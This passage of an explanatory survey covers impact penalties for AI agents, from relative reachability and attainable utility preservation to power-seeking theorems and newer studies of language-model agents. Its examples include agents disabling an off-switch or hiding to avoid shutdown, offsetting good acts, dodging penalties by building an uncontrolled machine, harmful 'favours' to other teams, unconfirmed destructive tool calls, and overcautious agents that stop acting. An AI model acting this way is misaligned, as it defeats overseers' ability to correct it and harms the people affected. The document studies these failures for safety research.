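In this formula, $s_t$ is the current state, $b_t$ is the baseline state and $|S|$ is the number of states. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses of reachability add to the penalty. Suppose a world has 100 states, each with a reachability of 0.9 from the baseline. An act that puts two of them out of reach has a penalty of 0.018, and one that puts 50 out of reach has a penalty of 0.45. Once the box is in the corner, the agent can't reach any state in which the box is somewhere else. The short route therefore has a higher penalty, and the agent takes the longer one.

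Subtracting a weighted penalty from the task reward is more flexible than banning irreversible acts. A ban would stop a robot from making an omelette, however much anyone wanted it, because the robot would have to break eggs. With a penalty, the robot can break the eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but saving a little time is not enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase in its path.

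For each penalty in each world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the highest performance score. The agent could not see this score, which included safety. The experiments therefore show how well each penalty can work with a good weight, but the designers of a real system would have no such score for choosing one.

### The sushi and the vase

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, but this choice can make the agent interfere with events unrelated to its task. In one test world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. An agent without any penalty left the sushi alone most of the time. An agent with the relative reachability penalty and the starting-state baseline took it off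 the belt, because once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it.

Comparing the world with a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start removes this problem, since the person eats the sushi in that world too. But it brings back the offsetting seen with Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline. In another test world, a belt carries a vase towards its end, where it will break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the agent incurs a further penalty for every step on which the real vase stays whole. To avoid these penalties, the agent lifts the vase off, collects its points, and puts the vase back on the belt to break.

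Turner and his co-authors introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for its last step only. The penalty for each change then applies once, when the agent makes it. After the rescue, the next comparison starts from a world in which the vase is already safe, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

Comparing the two worlds immediately after the step would miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later. By the time it breaks, the baseline world also has a vase on the belt, so the agent receives no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run both worlds forward with the agent inactive, a procedure called a *rollout*, and compare them at every later step, giving less weight to more distant steps.

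The results for relative reachability with discounting were as follows.

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt | Box in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Saves the vase | Avoids the corner |
| Inaction since the start | Leaves the sushi | Puts the vase back | Avoids the corner |
| Inaction for one step | Leaves the sushi | Saves the vase | Avoids the corner |

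Without discounting, the agent also saved the vase under the older inaction baseline. Lifting the vase off closes no options, because the agent can always put it back, so there is no penalty to offset. But without discounting, the agent is not penalized for any reversible change, however inconvenient.

The exact calculation covers every pair of states, so a world with a billion states would have a billion billion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical beyond toy worlds and suggest using a sample of representative states.

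### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner and his co-authors start from how people use these systems. Designers write a reward function, watch what the agent does, and correct the function when they notice a mistake. This solves the problem if a factory robot has only gone to the wrong place. If the robot has broken an expensive machine, the correction is too late, because nobody can now achieve the goal that the correct reward function specifies.

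The agent doesn't know the correct reward function. Turner and his co-authors conjecture that it may not need to, because an act that damages the prospects of one goal tends to damage many others. Spilled paint, for example, is bad for every objective that involves a clean floor. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), therefore gives the agent a set of *auxiliary rewards*. These are used only to measure how much an act changes what the agent could achieve, and the agent is not supposed to pursue them.

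With auxiliary rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$, the agent maximizes

$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)\right|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the task, $a_0$ is doing nothing, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ under auxiliary reward $R_i$. The denominator scales the penalty so that multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by 100 doesn't make it 100 times larger. The weight $\lambda$ roughly reflects how much the designers suspect that $R$ is wrong.

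The robot in the corridor can reach the kitchen freely but needs a key for the storeroom. Doing nothing has a value of 9 for the kitchen and 8.1 for the storeroom, so the scale is 17.1. Destroying the key reduces the storeroom value to 0, and the penalty is $8.1/17.1$, or about 0.47. Picking up the key raises the storeroom value from 8.1 to 9, and the penalty is $0.9/17.1$, or about 0.05. The penalty gives the robot a reason to spare the key even when its only task is to reach the kitchen.

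Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP. It has one auxiliary reward for each state, given for reaching that state, and it penalizes only losses in the agent's ability to earn these rewards.

### Why gains count as well as losses

The vertical bars in the formula mean that the agent is penalized for becoming either more or less able to achieve the auxiliary goals. This seems odd at first, since nobody minds an agent getting better at what they really want.

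Suppose doing nothing gives two auxiliary rewards values of 4 and 6. A modest act uses up some material and leaves them at 4 and 5. A power-gaining act seizes a second factory and raises them to 9 and 10. The scale is 10.

| Act | Auxiliary values | Total change | Scaled penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4, 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest act | 4, 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Power-gaining act | 9, 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

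The modest act scores $1 - 0.1\lambda$ and the power-gaining act scores $1.5 - 0.9\lambda$. The agent prefers the modest act when $0.8\lambda > 0.5$, or $\lambda > 0.625$. When $\lambda$ is above 10, it does nothing. If the penalty counted only losses, the power-gaining act would have no penalty, and the agent would choose it for any $\lambda$.

*Conservative Agency* gives a more specific reason for penalizing gains as well as losses. The designers have to be able to correct the agent, but it may foresee that they are about to switch it off. Once off, it can achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so hiding somewhere in the factory would make its auxiliary values much higher than they would otherwise have been. The agent would incur a large penalty for hiding if any change were penalized, but none if only losses were.

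Before AUP, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had suggested limiting an agent's influence by keeping it out of positions from which it could easily cause side effects, even when those positions would be convenient. One candidate measure of influence was *empowerment*, which is based on how much information an agent's actions carry about future states. Turner and his co-authors object that its value depends too much on how the designers encode the actions.

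Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains as well as losses can get in the way of desirable changes more than penalizing only losses would. Such a penalty applies when an agent acquires a new tool, even if the tool would help it do its job better.

### Five small worlds

Turner and his co-authors tested AUP in five small grids. In *Options*, the agent can push a crate irretrievably into a corner. In *Damage*, it can bump into a person who walks back and forth. In *Correction*, it gets switched off after two steps unless it disables the switch. *Offset* is the world with the vase on the belt. In *Interference*, a pallet moves towards a person and the agent can block it.

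The agent received 30 random auxiliary rewards in each trial, and $\lambda$ was 0.67. The researchers then changed one feature of the design at a time.

| Version | Worlds it failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |
| AUP in full | None |
| AUP compared with the starting state | Correction, Interference |
| AUP compared with inaction since the start | Offset |
| AUP counting only losses | Correction |
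| AUP without rollouts | Correction |
| Relative reachability | Correction, Offset |

The penalty fails without rollouts because $Q$ is calculated as if the agent will do as well as possible for the auxiliary reward after the present step. Suppose the only auxiliary reward gives 1 point for every step on which the agent is running. With the discount factor of 0.996 used in the experiments, disabling the switch now has a value of 250. Doing nothing now has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty is only 1. A rollout compares an agent that has disabled the switch with one that has waited and been switched off, which raises the penalty to about 250.

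These results support using a stepwise baseline and counting gains more than they support using auxiliary rewards. The relative reachability agent in the table didn't use a stepwise baseline or count gains, and Turner and his co-authors expect that it would pass all five tests if it did both.

They were more surprised that random auxiliary rewards worked, and that five were enough in the *Options* world. They argue that if the prospects of different goals were unrelated, it would take an enormous number of random rewards before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". It is fair to infer that these prospects are related in a grid with a few dozen states, where a stuck crate gets in the way of almost everything. It is less clear that the inference carries over to a world where an agent could harm people without losing any of its own options.

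The tests also showed that the agent never finished its task when $\lambda$ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could earn no auxiliary reward, so finishing the task had the same penalty as being switched off.

### A definition of power

The idea that most goals give an agent reason to seek power was still informal at this point. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by averaging over reward functions:

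$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward an agent starting in state $s$ can expect to collect if the reward function is $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step, so power doesn't grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

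Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. An agent with nine states to choose from has a power of 9/10.

Power is an average over goals, so gains for some goals can cancel losses for others. AUP adds up the size of every change, so nothing cancels. An action with a small AUP penalty therefore cannot change the agent's power much, at least as measured by the auxiliary rewards. However, an agent that swapped one ability for another of equal value would receive a penalty even though its power stayed the same.

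### Why most goals favour keeping options open

The paper's main theorem concerns agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future. For such an agent, only the long-run pattern matters, such as staying in one state or repeating a cycle of states. Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of long-run patterns that the agent could end up in. The theorem has two conditions:

- $A$ contains a copy of $B$. This means that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the patterns in $B$ into patterns in $A$.
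- The patterns in $A$ and $B$ have no states in common with the agent's other patterns, leaving aside any that are never strictly best for any reward function.

If both conditions hold, then for most reward functions, ending up in $A$ is at least as good for the agent as ending up in $B$. If $A$ also has a pattern outside the copy that is strictly best for some reward function, the claim is false when $A$ and $B$ are swapped.

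"Most" here refers to the versions of a reward function produced by shuffling its rewards among the states. For any reward function, at least as many versions have a best pattern in $A$ but not in $B$ as have one in $B$ but not in $A$.

For example, a robot might be able to shut down for good or settle in any one of three rooms. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four final states. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other 18, although none includes a separate reward for survival. The paper makes the same argument about the video game Pac-Man. A player who dies is stuck on a single final screen, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

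A separate result covers agents with any discount factor, but it requires a closer match between the futures that follow two actions. One action's futures must contain a copy of the other's, and the agent must have no other way to reach the same states.

The theorem makes part of Bostrom's thesis precise, and it covers long series of choices, which part of Gallow's criticism left out. But it has considerable limits. It assumes that agents are optimal, that their world has a finite number of states, and that they can see all of it, and each of these assumptions is usually false for a trained system. The theorem also describes where agents tend to end up, and the paper includes an example in which gaining power on the way would be a detour for most goals. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

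A further objection is that designers don't choose reward functions by shuffling rewards among states. A designer who rewards a robot only for shutting down will get a robot that shuts down, and the other arrangements of rewards are irrelevant. The paper acknowledges that some arrangements may be more likely in practice than others. The theorem is most informative when nobody knows what goal an agent has acquired, which is also the situation impact penalties are meant for. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral dissertation, extends the results to policies that are only close to optimal.

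### SafeLife

The five grids had a few dozen states each and one possible side effect per level. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced a much harder test. They wrote that both penalties needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has. The agent moves around the grid and creates or destroys cells. It can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it, because no cells are born or die in the eight squares around the agent.

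Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns in marked areas in three of the tasks, and for removing red cells in the fourth. The grids also contained green cells, which had no effect on the reward. Disturbing them counted as a side effect, which the researchers scored by comparing the green cells at the end of each episode with those that would have been there without the agent.

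SafeLife has billions of states, so assigning a random reward to each state was impractical. The researchers let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and used the resulting observations to train an encoder, a network that compressed each view of the grid into a single number. They used this number as the only auxiliary reward, regardless of what it represented. Over the next million steps, they estimated how much of this reward the agent could obtain in each situation. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, they trained the agent on its task with the penalty, gradually raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1. This version averaged the changes in value and left out the scale.

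The table compares AUP with an agent that the same algorithm trained without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% of the unpenalized agent's |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The researchers also tried a cruder penalty, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. In the easy building task, agents with either penalty did well at sparing green cells. In the other two tasks where little moved by itself, the agent with the cruder penalty spared more green cells than the AUP agent, but it earned less reward in all three tasks. In the task where cells appeared at random, it usually wandered and earned no reward. AUP penalized the agent little for moving crates,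 since the agent could always put them back.

AUP sometimes improved performance on the task, which was a surprise. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. Turner and colleagues suggest that they may be right about perfect agents, but that the penalty might happen to give useful guidance to agents that are still learning.

The researchers could not explain some results. In the small grids, more auxiliary rewards had meant fewer side effects, but in SafeLife one auxiliary reward worked well and four or eight worked less well. With the default settings on the easy task, AUP had 28 per cent of the unpenalized agent's side effects in the main comparison, which tested agents on the grids they had trained on, and just over half in a later experiment with other random grids. When the researchers raised the final value of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5,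 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

The SafeLife results were good evidence in 2020 that the penalty could work outside toy worlds. But the side-effect score counts only green cells, so the results show that the agents left fragile things alone. They provide little evidence of whether AUP would restrain an agent with a real opportunity to gain power.

### Letting another machine do it

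Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the earlier proposal, found a way around AUP's penalty on power. In the example with the two factories, the agent received a penalty of 0.9 for seizing the second factory because its auxiliary values rose from 4 and 6 to 9 and 10. Suppose it instead builds a separate machine, which it does not control, that seizes the factory and uses it for the agent's task. Because the agent doesn't control the machine, it is no better able to achieve the auxiliary goals than before. Its values stay at 4 and 6 and the penalty is zero, although a powerful machine is now working toward the agent's goal.

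Naiff and Goel explain which penalties an agent can avoid by letting another machine become more able in its place. AUP and relative reachability both measure what *the agent* can do, so a penalty of this kind that discourages gains in ability doesn't count the other machine's gains. The agent can't avoid a penalty on losses this way, because a second machine does nothing to restore an ability that the agent has lost. However, relative reachability penalizes only losses, so the agent can gain a great deal of power without penalty. It can then do a lot of damage and still have access to as many states as before.

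The loophole works only if the agent does not control the machine once it starts, because the machine's actions would otherwise count as the agent's own. The penalty for building the machine must also not be too large. Naiff and Goel consider these conditions easy to meet. They add that the agent may not need a machine if it can persuade a person to act for it. None of the five small worlds could have revealed the problem, because the agent could only move or wait in them.

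A measure such as Armstrong and Levinstein's twenty billion questions would not have this loophole, since it depends on the state of the world, whoever changed it. But it misses losses such as being locked in a room. Another possible fix is to measure what *people* can still achieve, because a machine that took something away from them would lower that figure whoever had built it. Turner and colleagues cite earlier experiments with this kind of measure, in which an agent that increased a human player's control over the game behaved helpfully and one that reduced it behaved as an opponent. Designers using such a measure would have to specify who counts as a person and which abilities matter, so they would still have to make some of the judgements that impact penalties were supposed to avoid.

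### When doing nothing is the wrong comparison

The stepwise baseline assumes that doing nothing for a moment is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the counterexample of a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would mean a crash, so the baseline always contains a wrecked car. Spilling coffee on the seats does no further damage compared with that wreck, so the agent can spill it without penalty. Lindner and colleagues add that going back to a baseline set at the start doesn't help if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving. The designers could replace "do nothing" with "follow the road", but they would have to work out a separate default for every task. Some environments have no action that amounts to doing nothing.

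The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive for offsetting that people want. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout is computed as if the robot does nothing after opening the door, so the robot is penalized for the broken vase at once, whether or not it then closes the door. If the penalty also counts gains, closing the door could increase the penalty, because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken. Assuming inaction after each step is also a problem for any act that only makes sense as part of a series. A robot that jumps is penalized for a future in which it doesn't try to land.

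Lindner and colleagues suggest separating the consequences of finishing the task from the consequences of the means. The robot should not undo the vase's rescue, which is a consequence of the task, but it should close the door, which it opened only as a means. Given a causal diagram, the agent could avoid interfering with anything that follows from the goal and be free to undo the rest. This works when the task has a definite goal state, but they leave open how to do it when reward accumulates gradually.

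Naiff and Goel propose a compromise that does not require a diagram. The agent commits to a plan for a limited period and compares the plan with doing nothing for that whole period. This gives it a reason to close the door before it leaves, but no reason to undo something it did a year ago. However, it could still undo its own good work within the period, and the penalty would not cover effects that appear later.

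The scale in AUP's formula is another reason the penalty depends on how the designers divide behaviour into steps. In the factory example, the power-gaining act raised the total of the auxiliary values from 10 to 19 and had a penalty of 0.9. If the agent could make the same gain in nine equal steps, the scale would rise along with the total. The penalties would be 1/10, 1/11 and so on down to 1/18, which add up to about 0.67, so gradual growth would be penalised less than sudden growth. A fixed scale would prevent this, but the penalty would then depend again on the size of the auxiliary rewards.

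### Good changes and bad ones

Neither penalty distinguishes welcome changes from unwelcome ones unless the designers build that distinction in. Designers can do this with AUP by choosing auxiliary rewards that reflect what they care about. Lindner and colleagues reply that this brings back the original difficulty, since the designers could get those rewards wrong too.

*Conservative Agency* suggests a middle way. Designers might first train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make things with the factory's equipment. When they later give it a more ambitious task, they can use the values it learned from the earlier tasks as the auxiliary rewards. The agent would then incur a penalty for breaking vases, making a mess or damaging the equipment, even though nobody wrote rules against these. This seems easier than specifying everything people value, but it protects only what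 the earlier tasks depended on.

Lindner and colleagues also propose using a high penalty as a signal for the agent to stop and ask the designer, particularly when the action would also earn a lot of reward for the task. A person would then separate good changes from bad ones, so the penalty would not have to.

The researchers who developed these methods have been cautious about them. Krakovna and colleagues call avoiding the failures in their test worlds a bare minimum, and say there may be other bad incentives they haven't considered. After the SafeLife experiments, Turner and colleagues expected AUP to keep scaling to useful applications, but they warned developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty. They added that a developer may be tempted to weaken the penalty to get ahead of competitors if it makes a system worse at its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*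 still builds on AUP in 2026.

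## Impact penalties applied to language-model agents

AUP is hard to apply to a language-model agent that reads email and edits files, because it has no table of states and nobody can work out the best way for it to pursue a random goal from any given moment. Some researchers have kept the form of the penalty and changed what it measures. Others use simple rules about which actions need permission, or written instructions to avoid side effects.

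### Scores in place of attainable rewards

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati present a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight. The main agent proposes a few possible actions and gives each a score $U$ for how well it serves the task. One of the actions is always a cautious default, $a_0$, such as doing nothing or asking a person. Several *overseers* then score the same actions. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple safety check, or anything else that produces a number. The penalty for action $a$ in situation $s$ is

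$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

where $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$ and $N$ is the number of overseers. The system carries out the action with the highest $U - \lambda\Delta$, and chooses the default if there is a tie. This is AUP's penalty with the overseers' scores in place of the action values $Q_i$. Overman and Bayati leave out the scale because they adjust $\lambda$ anyway.

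Suppose someone asks an agent to free up disk space, and two overseers rate the safety of each action out of 10.

| Action | $U$ | Overseers' scores | $\Delta$ | Total, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Total, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Total, $\lambda = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user first | 3 | 9, 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 | **3** |
| Delete temporary files | 6 | 8, 9 | 1 | 5.9 | **5.5** | 2 |
| Delete the whole folder | 9 | 2, 3 | 13 | **7.7** | 2.5 | −43 |

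The agent deletes only the temporary files when $\lambda$ is between 0.25 and 3. It deletes the whole folder when $\lambda$ is lower and asks the user when $\lambda$ is higher.

An overseer reads the proposed action, so it can object to a separate machine that would gain power in the agent's place, provided it recognises what the machine is for. AUP's penalty would miss such a machine. However, the formula no longer refers to power or lost options, so the penalty covers them only if some overseer's score does.

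The absolute value also makes less sense here. AUP had a reason to penalize gains in ability, but there is no similar reason to penalize a higher safety score. If both overseers gave the default 5 and another action 10, the safer action would get a penalty of 10. This matters little when the default already scores near the top.

The penalty is also no longer part of the agent's own objective. A separate program applies it to the agent's list of proposed actions, so the agent doesn't have to aim for low impact. However, the overseers judge one action at a time, so they could miss a harmful plan made up of ordinary-looking steps.

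### Letting violations set the weight

The weight $\lambda$ is as hard to choose as Armstrong and Levinstein's $\mu$. Overman and Bayati ask the designers for a target $\alpha$ instead, which is the average loss they are prepared to accept. After each step the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and changes the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

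The number $\eta$ sets how fast the weight $\lambda$ changes. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 1$, a violation with a loss of 1 raises $\lambda$ by 0.95, and a safe step lowers it by 0.05. One violation therefore offsets 19 safe steps. If $\lambda$ ends where it began, exactly one step in 20 was a violation, which matches the designers' target of 5 per cent.

In general, adding up all the changes gives

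$$\text{average loss} = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_{t+1} - \lambda_0}{\eta\,(t+1)}$$

The average can stay above $\alpha$ only if $\lambda$ keeps rising. Overman and Bayati prove that it can't. Once $\lambda$ passes some threshold $\bar\lambda$, the penalty outweighs any gain in $U$ and the agent always chooses the default. They assume that the default never causes a loss, so $\lambda$ then falls. The average loss after $t+1$ steps is therefore at most

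$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

In the disk example $\bar\lambda$ is 3. If every situation were like that one, with $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 1$, the limit would be 9 per cent after 100 steps and 5.4 per cent after 1,000. With $\eta = 0.1$ the weight rises more slowly, so the limit would be 36 per cent after 100 steps.

This guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one arranged by an enemy, but it requires the overseers to notice *some* difference between the default and every other action. Deleting the whole folder gains 6 points of $U$ over asking, so the default beats it once $\lambda$ reaches $6/13$, or about 0.46. If the overseers' scores had differed by only 0.1 in total, $\lambda$ would have to reach 60, and if they had not differed at all, no value of $\lambda$ would be enough. The default must also be harmless, so doing nothing would be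 a bad default for a car on a winding road.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average of the losses the system observes, so a single catastrophe can still happen. If an agent wipes a company's only backup, it incurs a loss of at most 1. $\lambda$ then rises and the agent becomes more careful, but this doesn't restore the backup. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare disasters, and recommend monitoring individual actions separately to guard against them.

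The guarantee also does not cover harm that nobody notices, which the system records as a safe step and responds to by lowering the weight. If its judge misses half of all violations, an observed rate of 5 per cent means a true rate of about 10 per cent. Random errors that cancel out matter much less, since their effect on the average shrinks over time. Late reports are also tolerable if the delay has a fixed limit.

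Another weakness of the basic algorithm is that it sets no lower limit on $\lambda$. If no harmful action is available for 1,000 steps, $\lambda$ falls from 0 to −50 with the settings above, and the formula then rewards the agent for actions that the overseers score differently from the default. The agent could commit 53 violations in a row before $\lambda$ became positive, and the average would still be about 5 per cent. Keeping $\lambda$ at or above zero prevents this without weakening the guarantee.

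### Two adventure games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based adventure games in which a player can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Each scene offers about five actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, scored each action from 0 to 10 for its value in the game. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust.

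Separate calls to Sonnet counted the violations in each action, using the benchmark's 13 categories. The default was the action with the fewest violations, since the games have no equivalent of doing nothing. The loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum, so when every action involved violations, the agent incurred no loss by choosing the one with the fewest. The researchers started with $\lambda = 0$, set $\eta$ to 0.1, and ran each version ten times for 100 steps in each of two games.

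| Version | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates came close to the targets. The 5 per cent target was slightly too strict for runs of this length, as expected, because the bound takes time to tighten. In the first game, the 15 per cent target removed about two-fifths of the violations without visibly reducing the reward. In the second game, the same target reduced the reward by about a fifth.

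These results are good evidence that the weight adjusts itself as intended, but weaker evidence that the method would make an agent safe. The same violation count defined both the default and the loss, so the default was harmless by construction, and the system had access to the least harmful action in every scene before it acted. An agent working in an office would not have that information. The count can also exceed 1 in a single step, whereas the proof assumes a loss of at most 1. Finally, the experiment measured lies, thefts and similar acts, which are weak evidence of whether an agent would gather power.

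A smaller experiment compared the method with AUP at a fixed weight. The agent crossed a grid where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Both versions harmed animals on about 22 or 23 per cent of steps, but the adjustable version earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed one. In a sample winter run of 70 steps, the fixed version once stood still for 33 steps, while the adjustable version visited almost twice as many squares. The adjustable version did more harm in that run (55 against 19) but less in the summer run (61 against 88). Its total harm over the two runs was slightly higher because the loss recorded only whether a step hurt any animals, not how many.

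### Penalizing harm to people who are absent

Side effects can also arise when agents help one another. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) had pairs of language-model agents work on shared code. Each agent had its own task and files. An agent that needed a change to the other's file was supposed to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer stopped responding after the first two tasks. The file's owner could still make the change directly, which the researchers call a favour. Nobody had told the agents to do favours or rewarded them for it.

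Some tasks were traps, in which the obvious change would break an absent team's service. In one, an agent needed to handle pages of 1,000 items. The owner could raise the shared limit from 100 to 1,000 for everyone, which would cause the break, or add a separate setting for that one use, which would not. Every trap had a harmless solution like the separate setting. A favour counted as harmful if the absent team's tests failed and undoing the favour made them pass again.

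The researchers then tried to reduce the harm without stopping the help. They ran 200 trap tasks in each of three conditions, with both agents using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. One condition penalized harm to the absent team. The other two only reported broken tests afterward, along with either a list of the edited files or the exact change responsible.

| Condition | Favours granted | Harmful share of favours | Harmful favours in 200 tasks |
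|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 |
| Report listing edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 |
| Report naming the exact change | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, but it also reduced the total number of favours, so the agents that needed help finished fewer tasks. In some cases the owner switched to a safer solution. In others it did nothing, including one case where the favour it had done without the penalty was harmless. Earlier impact penalties produced the same overcaution in gridworlds. The reports reduced harm almost as much as the penalty did, and the agents helped more often.

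This comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect, because the agents in that condition also received repeated feedback about harm. The penalty was also much narrower than Armstrong and Levinstein's, covering only one kind of damage to known victims. It worked because the researchers had written tests that could detect that damage. A real company may not have a test for every team its agents could affect.

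The choice of model made a larger difference than the penalty. In the main experiment, which had no penalty, 0 to 1.4 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5.5's favours on trap tasks were harmful, compared with up to 75 per cent of Gemini 3.7 Flash's.

### Marking the tools that cannot be undone

Developers of tool-using agents can simply mark which tools have irreversible effects, instead of calculating reachability. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) introduces EffectWorld, a simulated office in which every tool has one of four labels.

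| Label | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
| Read | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Move a meeting | Read the current state first |
| Destructive | Delete an event, send an email | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

The labels depend on each tool's consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but the email tool is labeled destructive because the sender can't make the recipients unread the message. A program can replay the agent's actions and check them against the labels, so no human or other model has to judge them. No one has to choose a penalty weight, because a destructive act without confirmation is a violation however useful it was.

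Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on examples of correct behaviour. Before this training, it completed 53 per cent of 498 office tasks and made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls. Afterwards it completed 99 per cent, and one version made no violations. The models were also tested on 547 tasks in an online shop whose tools were not in the training examples. The untrained model completed 74 per cent of these and made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls, while the main trained version completed 83 per cent but made 24. Of the 28 tasks that involved buying something, the trained versions paid without asking in 13 to 19.

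This is probably because the models had learned to ask before using particular tools rather than a general rule about irreversible acts. They never saw the labels during this training. When the researchers added the labels to the tool descriptions and renamed some tools, unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance.

Further training against examples of bad actions had more effect. One such method, which contrasted good and bad actions, reduced the unconfirmed calls in the shop to 5, but the share of completed tasks was almost 17 percentage points lower than after the same amount of ordinary training. Most of the bad examples showed wasteful or mistaken calls, so greater caution does not fully explain the drop.

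All the models in this study were small, and larger ones may generalise better. The simulated user also approved every proposal it recognised, including those to delete or change the wrong thing. Its approval therefore provided only weak protection, as would that of a real person who approves requests without reading them.

### Low impact as a written norm

A developer can also tell a language model in ordinary words to keep its side effects small. In the October edition of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) lists controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce harm from execution errors, in which a model understands its task but makes a mistake in carrying it out. To guard against misunderstandings, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions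 where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents that have to fill in details missing from their instructions "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

An impact penalty needs a baseline, a measure of change and a weight, and an agent under such a penalty will accept any amount of impact for enough task reward. A norm stated in words avoids the need for all three, because the model interprets the words in each case. A model that understands ordinary language will rate killing a patient as more serious than moving a pebble, a distinction that the designers of impact measures found very hard to write down.

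However, a norm doesn't specify how large a side effect is acceptable for a given benefit, and nobody can calculate in advance how a model will respond to it. A norm also works only if the model is disposed to follow it, and understanding the norm doesn't guarantee that. The untrained model in EffectWorld often ignored written instructions to confirm before any irreversible action.

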